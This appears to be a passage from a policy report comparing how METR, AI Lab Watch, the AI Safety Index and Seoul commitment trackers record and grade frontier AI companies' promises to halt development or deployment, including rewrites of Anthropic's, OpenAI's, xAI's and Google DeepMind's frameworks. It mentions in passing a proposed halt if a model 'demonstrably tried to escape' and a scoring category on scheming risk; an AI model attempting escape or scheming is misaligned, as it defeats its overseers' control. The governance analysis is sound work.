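| G42 | Both | Deployment "must be restricted," capability development "must be paused" | G42 cannot achieve the required level of safeguards | Not stated |
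| Magic | Development | "Will halt" for missing tests; a pause "in the worst case" for a dangerous capability | A model passes set benchmark scores before the tests are ready, or its risk passes a "red-line" | The tests are ready, or Magic has mitigated or contained the capability |
| Naver | Deployment | "Should only deploy" with effective safeguards | The safeguards have not proved effective | The safeguards prove effective |
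| Google DeepMind | Both | None stated; examples of when the company may proceed | The model has reached a capability threshold | The company judges the risk acceptable |
| NVIDIA | Development | A mention of "mechanisms to pause" | "When necessary" | Not stated |

Amazon has one of the clearest deployment halts. The halt ends only when new safeguards are in place, and Amazon evaluates the model again after adding them. Protection is adequate if, for example, malicious actors cannot reliably get the dangerous capability out of the model. However, Amazon still decides which safeguards are "appropriate," and the promise covers only models "developed by Amazon," not other companies' models that Amazon offers to its customers. The promise also doesn't prevent Amazon from training a stronger model while it holds back the first.

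Microsoft promises more than Amazon because its pause also covers development, but its conditions are less exact. Other passages that METR excerpts from the framework partly clarify "sufficiently mitigate." Microsoft rates risk as low, medium, high or critical, and says it will apply safeguards to keep risk at medium. These ratings are qualitative, which Microsoft defends as useful flexibility while the science is still developing. The condition for ending the pause is even less exact. Read literally, mitigation practices could "evolve" because a university published a better method, even if Microsoft had not yet applied it to its own model. Amazon's wording, "identified and implemented," requires that the safeguards be in place.

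G42's clause is less strict than it sounds. It uses "must," as strong a verb as any in the survey, but a company could restrict deployment by selling a model to fewer customers rather than withholding it. G42 sets four levels of protection against misuse, the highest of which should resist jailbreaks even by state-backed attackers. According to the March edition, these levels apply to products that G42 deploys externally, so the clause may not cover a model used only in-house. The development half of the clause is firmer because it requires a pause whenever G42 cannot achieve the necessary level of security. The pause applies only to "further capabilities development," so G42 can continue safety work on the model, which the clause probably should allow.

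Magic's firmest promise fits METR's definition poorly. Magic promises to halt if tests are missing, but the halt ends once the tests exist, whatever the results. Its response to a dangerous capability is much less definite. If the risk passes a red line, Magic will adopt safety measures that "include delaying or pausing development in the worst case." A pause is one of the possible measures, and Magic decides what counts as the worst case. The promise about missing tests is still valuable, because a company that has not tested for a dangerous capability cannot know that it should stop.

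Google DeepMind's wording changed most while its marks stayed the same. In 2024 the company said it would put work on hold or take other precautions. In the version METR quoted in March 2025, the company's response plan "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold. By December the quoted passage no longer mentioned a hold. It explained when a model that had reached a capability threshold would count as posing an acceptable risk "for further development or deployment," and gave examples of what would qualify.

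These examples are sufficient conditions for going ahead. The passage doesn't say that Google DeepMind will proceed only if it meets them, or what happens if it meets none. It implies a halt only if the reader assumes that a model with an unacceptable risk has to wait. The company can also satisfy the security condition by applying the recommended level of protection, by matching the security of similar models, even if those models are badly protected, or by judging that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

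METR's halt entries may understate Google DeepMind's position on deployment, though. Under deployment safeguards, the March 2025 edition quotes the company's rule that general release happens only after a corporate governance body has found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The wording "only after" is firmer than anything METR quotes for the company under halts in either 2025 edition.

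NVIDIA's passage is the weakest of the seven. It describes early detection of risks, "coupled with" a way to pause, as key to NVIDIA's approach. It names no capability or missing safeguard that would trigger a pause, and nobody who would order one. The passage does suggest that NVIDIA has thought about how it would stop, and a company that intended to stop would need such a mechanism, but it doesn't promise that NVIDIA will use it.

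The counts would be lower if METR accepted only passages that direct a company to pause, withhold or restrict a model in plain words such as "will," "must" or "halt." Google DeepMind and NVIDIA would no longer count as having development halts, leaving six companies. Google DeepMind, Naver, OpenAI and xAI would no longer count as having deployment halts, leaving five. OpenAI would be excluded because the passages METR quotes describe an advisory group's recommendations and the leadership's right to accept remaining risk. xAI is borderline because a numerical limit on release implies that a model above the limit stays unreleased. The number of companies with both halts would fall from six to four (Anthropic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft).

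Even this stricter count covers only the framework versions that METR read. In December 2025, METR quoted version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, but its index now lists version 3.1. The December table is therefore best read as a record of what companies were promising at the end of 2025.

### What the law adds

The December edition prints extracts from the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 beside the companies' words. The Code's extract is closer to a halt rule than SB 53's. Companies that sign the Code agree to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or foreseeably soon won't be, the companies must take appropriate measures before proceeding. METR quotes this under both kinds of halt. The Code contains the "only if" that Google DeepMind's passage lacks, although the word "acceptable"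 leaves much to judgment.

METR quotes SB 53 only under deployment halts. The clause requires a large developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. A company could meet that requirement even if its reviews never led it to halt anything.

But SB 53 also requires large developers to "implement" and "comply with" the frameworks they publish, so the wording of a halt clause matters more in practice. If Amazon deployed a model despite a promise not to, the breach would be fairly easy to identify. It would be much harder to show that NVIDIA had failed to comply with a sentence about mechanisms. The law may therefore discourage companies from making firm promises, since vague ones are easier to keep. METR's method would give firm and vague promises the same mark.

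### Other surveys that describe without scoring

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on the components of safety frameworks, from November 2024, judged halt commitments more generously than METR did a few months later. It lists five components: risk identification, thresholds, assessment, mitigation and governance. Under mitigation, a company commits to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" if it lacks effective safeguards for a model above its threshold. The brief states that all existing frameworks included this commitment, and it cites those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Magic.

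The claim is plausible mainly because the phrase "appropriate action such as" is so broad. Google DeepMind's option of running more precise tests could qualify. The wording is firmer in a summary table in the same brief, under which companies should state "a commitment to pause development or deployment to the public" if the risk remains too high. Because of the "or," a company that promised only one kind of halt would satisfy the forum, while METR's separate entries would show that the other was missing. Amazon, a member of the forum, has promised only one of the two.

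The brief is more useful as evidence of what the industry had accepted. The forum drew it from the Seoul commitments, its members' frameworks and advice from experts, and presented it as a preliminary consensus among member companies. So by late 2024 the leading American developers agreed, at least on paper, that a framework should contain some commitment to pause. A company that now leaves one out departs from the industry's own advice and from what outside critics want.

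The UK AI Security Institute's *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) is also descriptive and assigns no scores. It summarizes current thinking among companies, governments and researchers about how to write an effective framework, so it is more a drafting guide than a count of commitments.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how frameworks differ in the way they define levels of risk, how often companies test their models, and how much buffer they leave between a test result and the capability threshold. These differences affect when a halt would begin, which METR's present-or-absent mark cannot show. Suppose two companies promise in identical words to stop training at the same threshold. One tests every month and acts on early warnings, while the other tests twice a year and waits until the model has clearly crossed the threshold. METR would mark a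 development halt as present for both, but the second company might train a dangerous model for months before its promise applied.

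## What do AI Lab Watch and the commitment trackers record?

AI Lab Watch scored companies mostly on their safety practices, so a halt commitment had little effect on its results. It listed companies' promises on a separate page, without scores. The trackers that follow the Seoul commitments record what each company that signed has published since. They show whether a company has a safety framework, but only some record whether it includes a halt commitment, and fewer still assess whether the framework is adequate.

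### The AI Lab Watch scorecard

When Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024, one of its deployment criteria came close to requiring a halt commitment. A company could meet it by keeping its most powerful models private or by offering them only through an API, which lets customers use a model without getting its weights. Otherwise, the company at least had to name a risk assessment result that would make it stop releasing weights. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore meet the criterion without promising to stop, but Meta, which published its weights, could not.

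Readers disagreed about how much credit a promise should earn. One objected that the site's training category gave too many points for voluntary commitments, which companies can easily break. Another thought the site should sometimes give more credit for plans. The site scored companies on whether they already had safeguards such as identity checks on customers, but this reader considered such checks hardly worthwhile for the low-risk models of 2024 and thought a credible plan to introduce them later might be enough. Stein-Perlman largely agreed, provided that the company had set a threshold for starting the checks and the threshold wasn't too high. But a company could then earn points just by saying that it would act. This problem is worse for halt commitments than for most safeguards, because the company has little to show except the promise until a model crosses the threshold.

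Stein-Perlman replaced the scorecard in 2025 and redid its content from scratch, according to AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*. The table shows the weights and scores AI Lab Watch (2025) displayed on 13 July 2025.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
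| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
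| **Weighted score** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

None of the seven categories mentions pausing in its name or description. The closest is planning, which covers how a company prepares for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon and safety turns out to be hard. A perfect planning score would add only 6 points to a company's total. The planning scores also don't follow the wording of the halt commitments. OpenAI scored 0 percent, although its framework required it to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold, while Google DeepMind scored highest with a framework that, at the time, stated only that its response "may involve" putting work on hold.

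The overall scores are no better a guide to halt commitments. Anthropic made the firmest promise about training, but roughly 21 of its 27 points came from risk assessment and safety research. Microsoft and xAI both scored 3 percent, even though Microsoft had promised to pause both development and deployment, while xAI had published only a draft framework in which METR found neither kind of halt.

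Several of AI Lab Watch's categories are relevant to whether a company would need to halt. A company needs good risk assessment to notice that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The misuse and security categories cover safeguards that a framework might then require, and no company scored above 12 percent on either. The security standard was high, since AI Lab Watch asked companies to prepare for attacks by the world's most capable cyber institutions by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Even so, companies this far from strong safeguards are the most likely to need a halt if dangerous capabilities arrive quickly.

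Stein-Perlman weighted the criteria by their current importance for safety and by how much they reveal about a company. He said the weights and many of the scores were judgment calls and wrote, "I endorse the words more than the numbers." In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site displayed so many numbers if he doubted them, Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing. Another reader asked what a score of 37 percent was supposed to mean. The scores are most useful for finding the evidence behind them, which visitors could read by clicking on any cell.

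He also started a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, about companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. As far as he knew, it was nearly the only outside analysis of those tests. Reading halt clauses doesn't show whether the tests are sound, and even a firm commitment has no effect if a company wrongly concludes that its model is below the threshold.

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025. Its scores therefore predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which appeared in 2026.

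### What makes a promise useful

Stein-Perlman considered the commitments page the best of the site's resources. In the post announcing it, AI Lab Watch advised companies to take good safety measures, announce them, and show that they were taking them. Announcing a measure makes a company more likely to follow through and may persuade other companies to do the same. Stein-Perlman also wanted companies to explain how they would respond to various situations, but to keep such plans distinct from binding commitments. NVIDIA's mention of "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" leaves unclear which of the two it is.

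Like Karnofsky, Stein-Perlman thought companies could make promises despite disagreement about the danger if they tied them to warning signs. For burdensome measures that do little good unless every leading company adopts them, he separately suggested that a company could promise to act if it were assured that all the others would too, and explain what kind of assurance it would accept. Such a promise depends on competitors' conduct, but it has the opposite effect of a competitor clause, because the company would have to do more once its rivals agreed. It would suit a development halt, since a company that stops training alone may fall behind. But a single holdout could keep the promise from ever taking effect.

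Stein-Perlman also listed good commitments that no company had made. One was to stop deploying a model once it has "demonstrably tried to escape." This would be a fairly firm deployment halt, triggered by something the model has done, so nobody would have to estimate what it might be able to do. The company could still argue about what counts as a demonstration, and the proposal doesn't specify when deployment could resume. The list also included concrete promises about external auditors and protection for whistleblowers, such as never using agreements that forbid former employees to criticize the company. These could help outsiders learn that a company had ignored a halt.

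### The Leverhulme Centre's review

Before he built the site, Stein-Perlman had helped score companies' policies in a rapid review he co-wrote. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research center at the University of Cambridge, published it in late 2023. On 27 October that year, shortly before its AI Safety Summit, the UK government released 42 recommended practices for AI companies. Six companies published their safety policies the same day at the government's request, and in the review Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared those policies with the recommendations.

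Under the heading "responsible capability scaling," the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) recommended "making preparations to pause development and/or deployment" if a model reached a risk threshold without the agreed safeguards. A company could follow this recommendation without making a halt commitment, but a written commitment without any preparation would not meet it.

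Fifteen researchers gave each company 2 points for every practice it met, 1 for one it might have met and 0 for one it didn't meet. At least two people assigned and checked each score. The team converted each company's total, out of a maximum of 84 points, into a percentage and a letter grade.

| Company | Score | Grade | Position on responsible capability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | The only company with a published policy |
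| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Still preparing its policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Policy unfinished, with preparations to pause still unclear |
| Amazon | 58% | E | No published policy |
| Meta | 48% | F | No published policy |

Each practice was worth 2 of the 84 points, so a single practice could change a company's total by at most 2.4 percentage points. A company that failed on preparing to pause but met every other practice would still have earned an A, with 98 percent. Microsoft, for example, tied for second place without a scaling policy of its own.

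None of the six companies, including Anthropic, which had published its promise to pause a month earlier, were prepared for worst-case misuse in the way the government recommended, which included being able to rapidly roll back or withdraw a model. This practice came from another part of the government's list, and the result is the review's most relevant finding for deployment halts. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues invited criticism of their approach and published their spreadsheet, so readers could enter different scores and see how the totals changed.

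### Checking the Seoul signatories

In *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, written when the commitments were announced in May 2024, Stein-Perlman checked which companies already complied with each paragraph. He worked "off the top of my head" from public information, but he looked directly for halt commitments, which most later trackers did not report separately. He found that Anthropic had promised to put specified safeguards in place before its models reached a threshold, or else pause. OpenAI had promised to reduce risk to an acceptable level, without specifying the safeguards in advance, and to pause as a "last resort." Google had promised to make a plan. He found nothing comparable from the other thirteen companies.

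Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had set thresholds. Anthropic had mostly defined its next threshold in terms of test results, but OpenAI and Google had not, so their commitments lacked a measurable trigger. Stein-Perlman cautioned that his check did not assess whether the thresholds were in the right place or whether the safeguards were sufficient. He considered both questions crucial but hard to evaluate.

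In the comments on the post, one reader proposed a stricter test, under which a company would have to name a red line beyond which even creating a model would be unsafe, and promise not to cross it until it had published a new framework and given the public a chance to scrutinize it. Another reader replied that no existing framework met this standard. Anthropic came closest, because it had promised to publish a new framework before moving to its next safety level, but it had not promised time for public scrutiny.

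METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, records whether signatories have a framework. It listed twelve with one and six without: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The index doesn't show whether a framework contains a halt commitment. It lists Cohere alongside Anthropic, although METR's survey found neither kind of halt in Cohere's framework.

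The Seoul Commitment Tracker also grades what companies published. The Midas Project reported on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component of their promise. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. METR's index also shows six original signatories without a framework for severe risks, so most of the Fs probably went to companies that had published nothing suitable.

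The tracker did not pass every company that had published a framework. Meta fell short even though its framework included a promise to stop development. xAI, which had published its draft, also fell short. The tracker criticized the thresholds of all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, as vague and incomplete, which makes any halt tied to those thresholds harder to enforce. The halt is one component of the Seoul promise, so it should count toward the result, but a letter grade for the whole framework doesn't show how much it counts, or whether a company with a B- lost marks for its halt clause.

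Analysts also have to decide whether a heavily qualified promise fulfills a commitment. Meta, for example, limited its protection against theft to what was "technically feasible and commercially practicable," but the Seoul halt commitment contains no exception for commercial cost. Analysts who check only whether a document exists would count Meta as compliant, while those who consider the qualification might not.

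| Assessment | Does it check for a framework? | Does it check for a halt? | Does it judge adequacy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, late 2023 | Yes, as part of the score | Preparations to pause | Partly, by comparison with government advice | Scores from 48% to 82% |
| *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Promises to pause from two of sixteen companies |
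| METR's index | Yes | No | No | Frameworks from twelve of twenty signatories |
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | Yes | As one component of the Seoul promise | Yes, in an overall grade | Ten of sixteen fell short; highest grade B- |

### Trackers and one-time scores

A tracker can include a company that has published no framework, which a study of published frameworks leaves out. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, and METR's survey also covers twelve. Mistral AI appears in neither set of results, but both Seoul trackers show that it missed the deadline. Without the trackers, a reader might think it was missing from a ranking by chance.

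Trackers can also show when a company has not kept a promise. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it took credit for following its framework, but Stein-Perlman noticed that it had not published the safety scorecard the framework promised. Someone who assessed only the framework's text might have given OpenAI credit for that promise.

A tracker of signed commitments can't be used to judge companies that never signed. DeepSeek made no Seoul commitment, so it had none to break, but AI Lab Watch could still compare it with six rivals and scored it 1 percent. One-time scoring also applies the same criteria to every company at about the same date. If a tracker's editor regrades only one company after it rewrites its framework, a difference between its grade and another company's may reflect a change in the editor's standards.

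A tracker keeps its advantage only while someone updates it. xAI replaced its draft framework with a full one in August 2025, a month after AI Lab Watch's July scores. Readers can at least see how old a dated score is, but they may mistake an abandoned tracker for a current one.

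## How does the AI Safety Index grade halt commitments?

The AI Safety Index has no separate grade for halt commitments. Reviewers see evidence about them while grading a company's safety framework and its plans for extreme risks, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give that evidence. Only the reviewers' average grades are public, so nobody outside the panel can tell how much a halt clause raised or lowered a company's grade.

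### From evidence to grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. It has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, including answers to a 35-question survey that five of the companies returned. They arranged the evidence in grading sheets, one set for each domain, and gave these to seven outside reviewers. The reviewers included computer scientists, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and governance specialists, such as Robert Trager of Oxford.

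Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade for a whole domain and doesn't grade the indicators separately. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3 points and an F 0, with pluses and minuses in between. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains. Not every reviewer grades every domain, and the institute doesn't set weights for the indicators within a domain. Under these rules, one reviewer could give a company an F in a domain for having no halt commitment while another ignored its absence.

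If five reviewers grade safety frameworks and one lowers a company from B to D because its halt clause is weak, the company's domain score falls by 0.4 points and its overall score by about 0.07. If all five do the same, the overall score falls by a third of a point. Even the smaller drop can change a company's letter grade if its score is near a boundary. OpenAI's overall grade dropped from C+ to C between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28.

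The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their own weights and keeping the grades consistent. Fixed weights would also involve judgment, but readers could see them and recalculate the results. The institute's method lets a reviewer respond to a serious flaw that would barely change a score calculated by formula. But because the reviewers' grades are confidential, readers can't tell whether any reviewer did this.

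### Where halts appear in the evidence

The safety frameworks domain has four indicators, which match the four dimensions of SaferAI's ratings: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Risk analysis and evaluation is the most relevant to halts, because the institute argues that companies without measurable limits cannot decide consistently when to halt development. Risk governance is also relevant because it covers who has the authority to stop a model.

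The existential safety domain covers AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. One of its four indicators is the company's strategy, under which companies should "specify clear criteria for when they would halt development/deployment." Much of the 2026 evidence about halts is in this domain's sheets, including OpenAI's conditional promise to "halt further development." But the strategy indicator's instructions leave the full evaluation of safety frameworks to the other domain. A reviewer could reasonably count a halt clause in both domains, or skip it in one, assuming it counted in the other.

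The existential safety grades are a weak measure of halt commitments. The reviewers put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers, but found no explicit safety strategy even at these three. A company could improve its halt clause considerably and still get a poor grade.

Two of the ten information-sharing indicators also involve promises or calls to stop. One concerns the Seoul commitments, and the other is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute issued that statement itself, so companies can gain or lose credit for their response to the institute's own campaign. The effect on the overall grade is probably small, but a refusal to sign is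 weak evidence of whether a company would honor its own framework.

The reviewers also depend on the institute to summarize the frameworks accurately. In the existential safety sheet, the institute writes that xAI "commits" to fully shutting down a system until it has a more targeted response. xAI wrote only that it "may" do so, as the institute correctly reports in its risk governance sheet. The mistake probably made little difference, since xAI received an F for existential safety anyway.

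### How much comes from SaferAI

The index relied on SaferAI most heavily in mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) states that its safety frameworks domain "imports" SaferAI's assessment. The reviewers received SaferAI's percentages as of 24 June 2025, including its scores on the hold criterion, which concerns whether a company puts development on hold when it cannot achieve the required safeguards. They then chose their own letter grades.

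SaferAI's overall scores were 36 percent for Anthropic, 34 percent for OpenAI, 26 percent for Meta, 22 percent for Google DeepMind and 19 percent for xAI. The panel also ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest, giving both a C, but it gave the other three companies a D+. The Future of Life Institute attributes the differences to how the reviewers weighted the criteria. One reviewer emphasized risk treatment and governance, reasoning that a company's understanding of a risk matters little if nobody has the power to act.

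That choice of weights would hurt Meta. It had the highest score of the five on the hold criterion, 90 percent, but only 19 percent on risk treatment and 15 percent on governance. SaferAI places the hold criterion under risk analysis, so a reviewer who gives less weight to risk analysis also gives less weight to the halt clause, perhaps without intending to. The reviewer's reasoning is sound, since a halt needs someone to order it, but Meta could end up level with xAI, which scored 10 percent on the hold criterion.

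The Future of Life Institute changed its approach in the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). It kept SaferAI's indicators but left all the scoring to its own reviewers, and it described the frameworks in prose. The Summer 2026 edition works the same way, although SaferAI also supplied evidence for it. Both editions present these descriptions alongside the EU's Code of Practice, and the 2026 edition adds American state laws. The institute told reviewers to treat the legal material as context, not as a grading standard.

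This gave the reviewers more independence but made the halt clauses harder to find. The 2026 sheets follow SaferAI's numbering only down to section 2.2, which covers turning a company's risk tolerance into measurable limits. The hold criterion is 2.2.4, one level further down, so it no longer has its own line. In section 2.2, the institute mentions a development halt only for OpenAI. Reviewers could compare five halt scores in one row in mid-2025, but in 2026 they had to gather the wording from different sheets.

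The Summer 2025 grades should therefore not count as independent confirmation of SaferAI's ratings, because the reviewers started from SaferAI's numbers, even though they were free to disagree with them. The 2026 grades are closer to a second opinion, but they cover the same questions and use some of the same evidence. If SaferAI had overlooked a qualification in a halt clause, the reviewers could easily have missed it too. Disagreement between SaferAI and the reviewers is more informative than agreement, because it shows that people with similar material reached different conclusions.

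As well as SaferAI's work, the index uses a list of safety research papers that Zach Stein-Perlman compiled for AI Lab Watch. The institute extended that list to count papers for the existential safety domain.

### The grades

The table lists the safety frameworks grades from the three editions and the domain scores that the institute published in 2025. The last two columns come from the Summer 2026 edition.

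| Company | Safety frameworks, Summer 2025 | Safety frameworks, Winter 2025 | Safety frameworks, Summer 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 | Overall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.15) | C+ (2.65) | B- | D+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.0) | C+ (2.55) | C+ | D+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.5) | C+ (2.45) | C | D | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ (1.5) | D+ (1.62) | C- | F | D+ (1.32) |
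| xAI | D+ (1.5) | D+ (1.50) | D | F | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | F (0) | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not in this edition | F (0.55) | D- | F | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | F (0) | F (0.55) | F | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not in this edition | Not in this edition | F | F | F (0.33) |

Some of these grades changed even though the framework did not. All three editions covered version 2 of OpenAI's framework, yet OpenAI's score rose by about half a point between the first two. Anthropic's score rose by the same amount over that period, while version 2.2 of its framework was still in force. xAI's score, by contrast, stayed at 1.5 when the company replaced its draft with a full framework. Its grade then fell from D+ to D, although it had not published a new version.

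Changes in the panel's membership may explain part of this. The panel had six members in Summer 2025, eight in Winter 2025 and seven in Summer 2026, and only four people served on all three panels. The evidence also changed, because the institute replaced SaferAI's percentages with prose.

The letter grades also changed meaning. In Summer 2025, a C meant that a framework would prevent catastrophic risks with "a moderate degree of confidence." In Summer 2026, it meant a basic framework that outlined risks and safeguards but lacked clear thresholds or detail about governance. Reviewers went from judging whether a framework would work to judging mostly how complete it was, and neither scale mentions halts.

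A framework can become more complete while its halt commitment gets weaker. Anthropic's grade rose to B- in the first edition published after the company dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The reviewers still considered its framework the most detailed and credited its thresholds, designated safety officer and provisions for outside review. The improvement may have been tiny, since a B- starts at 2.7 and Anthropic's previous score was 2.65. Even so, someone who used the grade to measure Anthropic's halt commitment would have concluded that it had become slightly stronger.

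The lowest grades are just as hard to interpret. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, so they have no halt clause, but they received a D- partly because they have dedicated safety teams. Their grade is only one step below that of xAI, which has a framework with numerical limits. DeepSeek and Mistral, which also have no framework, received an F.

The reviewers' written comments are more useful here than the letter grades because they identify what each framework is missing. In Summer 2025, the panel found that no company had set out concrete triggers for a pause that outsiders could verify, or a reliable way to enforce one. The 2026 comments are more specific about who decides. Reviewers found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. Meta's framework gave its board no stated power over deployment decisions,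 and xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. A company could fix any of these problems by adding a few sentences to its framework.

### Leaders who support a coordinated pause

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other in 2026, outside their frameworks, that they endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive also expressed support for a pause outside the company's framework.

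The institute points out that all this support is heavily conditional. A pause would begin only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time under identical, verifiable terms. No company committed to stopping first. The proposals also did not specify what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would adjudicate.

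These statements would be weaker halt commitments than most clauses in the companies' own frameworks, because they specify an action but no trigger and depend entirely on what competitors do. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a coordinated pause is a proposal for many companies and governments, meant to spare any one company the disadvantage of stopping alone.

These commitments deserve more criticism for their missing terms than for their dependence on others. Any one of these companies could publish the trigger it favors and the verification it would require, without pausing anything or waiting for an agreement. That would fit Stein-Perlman's idea of promises that take effect once rivals agree, and it would give rivals the specific offer they now lack.

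The institute makes this criticism in the index's introduction, but no indicator specifically measures support for a coordinated pause. Such support can still count in a company's favor. The institute lists OpenAI's call for global institutions that could slow development as a sign of progress, although the reviewers judged this and other companies' efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate."

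## How do the assessments treat a promise that has been rewritten?

Most assessors grade the current version of a safety framework and leave readers to work out what changed. SaferAI compares old wording with new, but it published its scores before February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training regardless of what its competitors did. The Future of Life Institute assessed Anthropic's new framework in its July 2026 index, describing the change as a retreat but giving the framework a higher grade than before.

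### Five rewritten frameworks

| Company | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 2.2 (May 2025): "will pause training" until a security standard is in place | Version 3.0 (February 2026): will delay in two situations, both defined by what competitors do |
| Google DeepMind | Early 2025: the response to a dangerous capability "may involve" a hold | Version 3.0 (September 2025): examples of when the company may proceed, including when its security matches that of similar models |
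| OpenAI | First framework (2023): no further development of a model whose risk is still "critical" after safeguards | Version 2 (April 2025): a halt until safeguards are specified, and a clause for adjusting requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system |
| xAI | Draft (February 2025): "would" temporarily shut down a dangerous system | August 2025: "may" do so |
| Meta | Version 1.1 (July 2025): "will stop" if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat | The framework behind its 2026 grade: more detail on identifying risks, and provisions on loss of control |

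xAI's change is the easiest to judge, because replacing "would" with "may" turns a promise into an option. But the same rewrite added the numerical limits that probably earned xAI its mark from METR for a deployment halt. Someone who compared the shutdown clauses would record a retreat, while someone who compared the release rules would record progress.

Google DeepMind's hold was already optional, so rewriting it weakened the commitment less. More importantly, the company can now justify going ahead by pointing to other companies' models. OpenAI kept the word "halt" but can now lower the requirements that lead to one. Meta's trigger already depended on rival models in 2025.

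### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic made its promise to pause more explicit before dropping it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind. In version 2.2, Anthropic stated the pause outright and defined its terms. A new model counted as comparable to the one that had triggered the rule if it had at least as much "effective compute," a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Anthropic could restart training once it met the security standard, even if the filters against misuse weren't ready. It also promised to run exercises for emergencies, including a pause in training.

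Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." An appendix lists the situations in which competitors' conduct would lead Anthropic to act. The first two situations apply only to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

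| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until it matches those competitors' overall level of safety |
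| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor has such a model, or soon will, and its safeguards are weak | No promise to delay |

The last row doesn't appear in the appendix, but it follows from the other three. Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for the rewrite and considers it likely enough to prepare for. The rewrite replaced a rule about when to stop with a procedure for deciding whether to stop. If the company went ahead, it would have to publish an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of continuing. If that comparison played a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, would both have to approve.

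Anthropic still makes some promises that don't depend on what other companies do, including one to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. But a model that crossed only the threshold for such weapons, without counting as highly capable, would not trigger either delay commitment.

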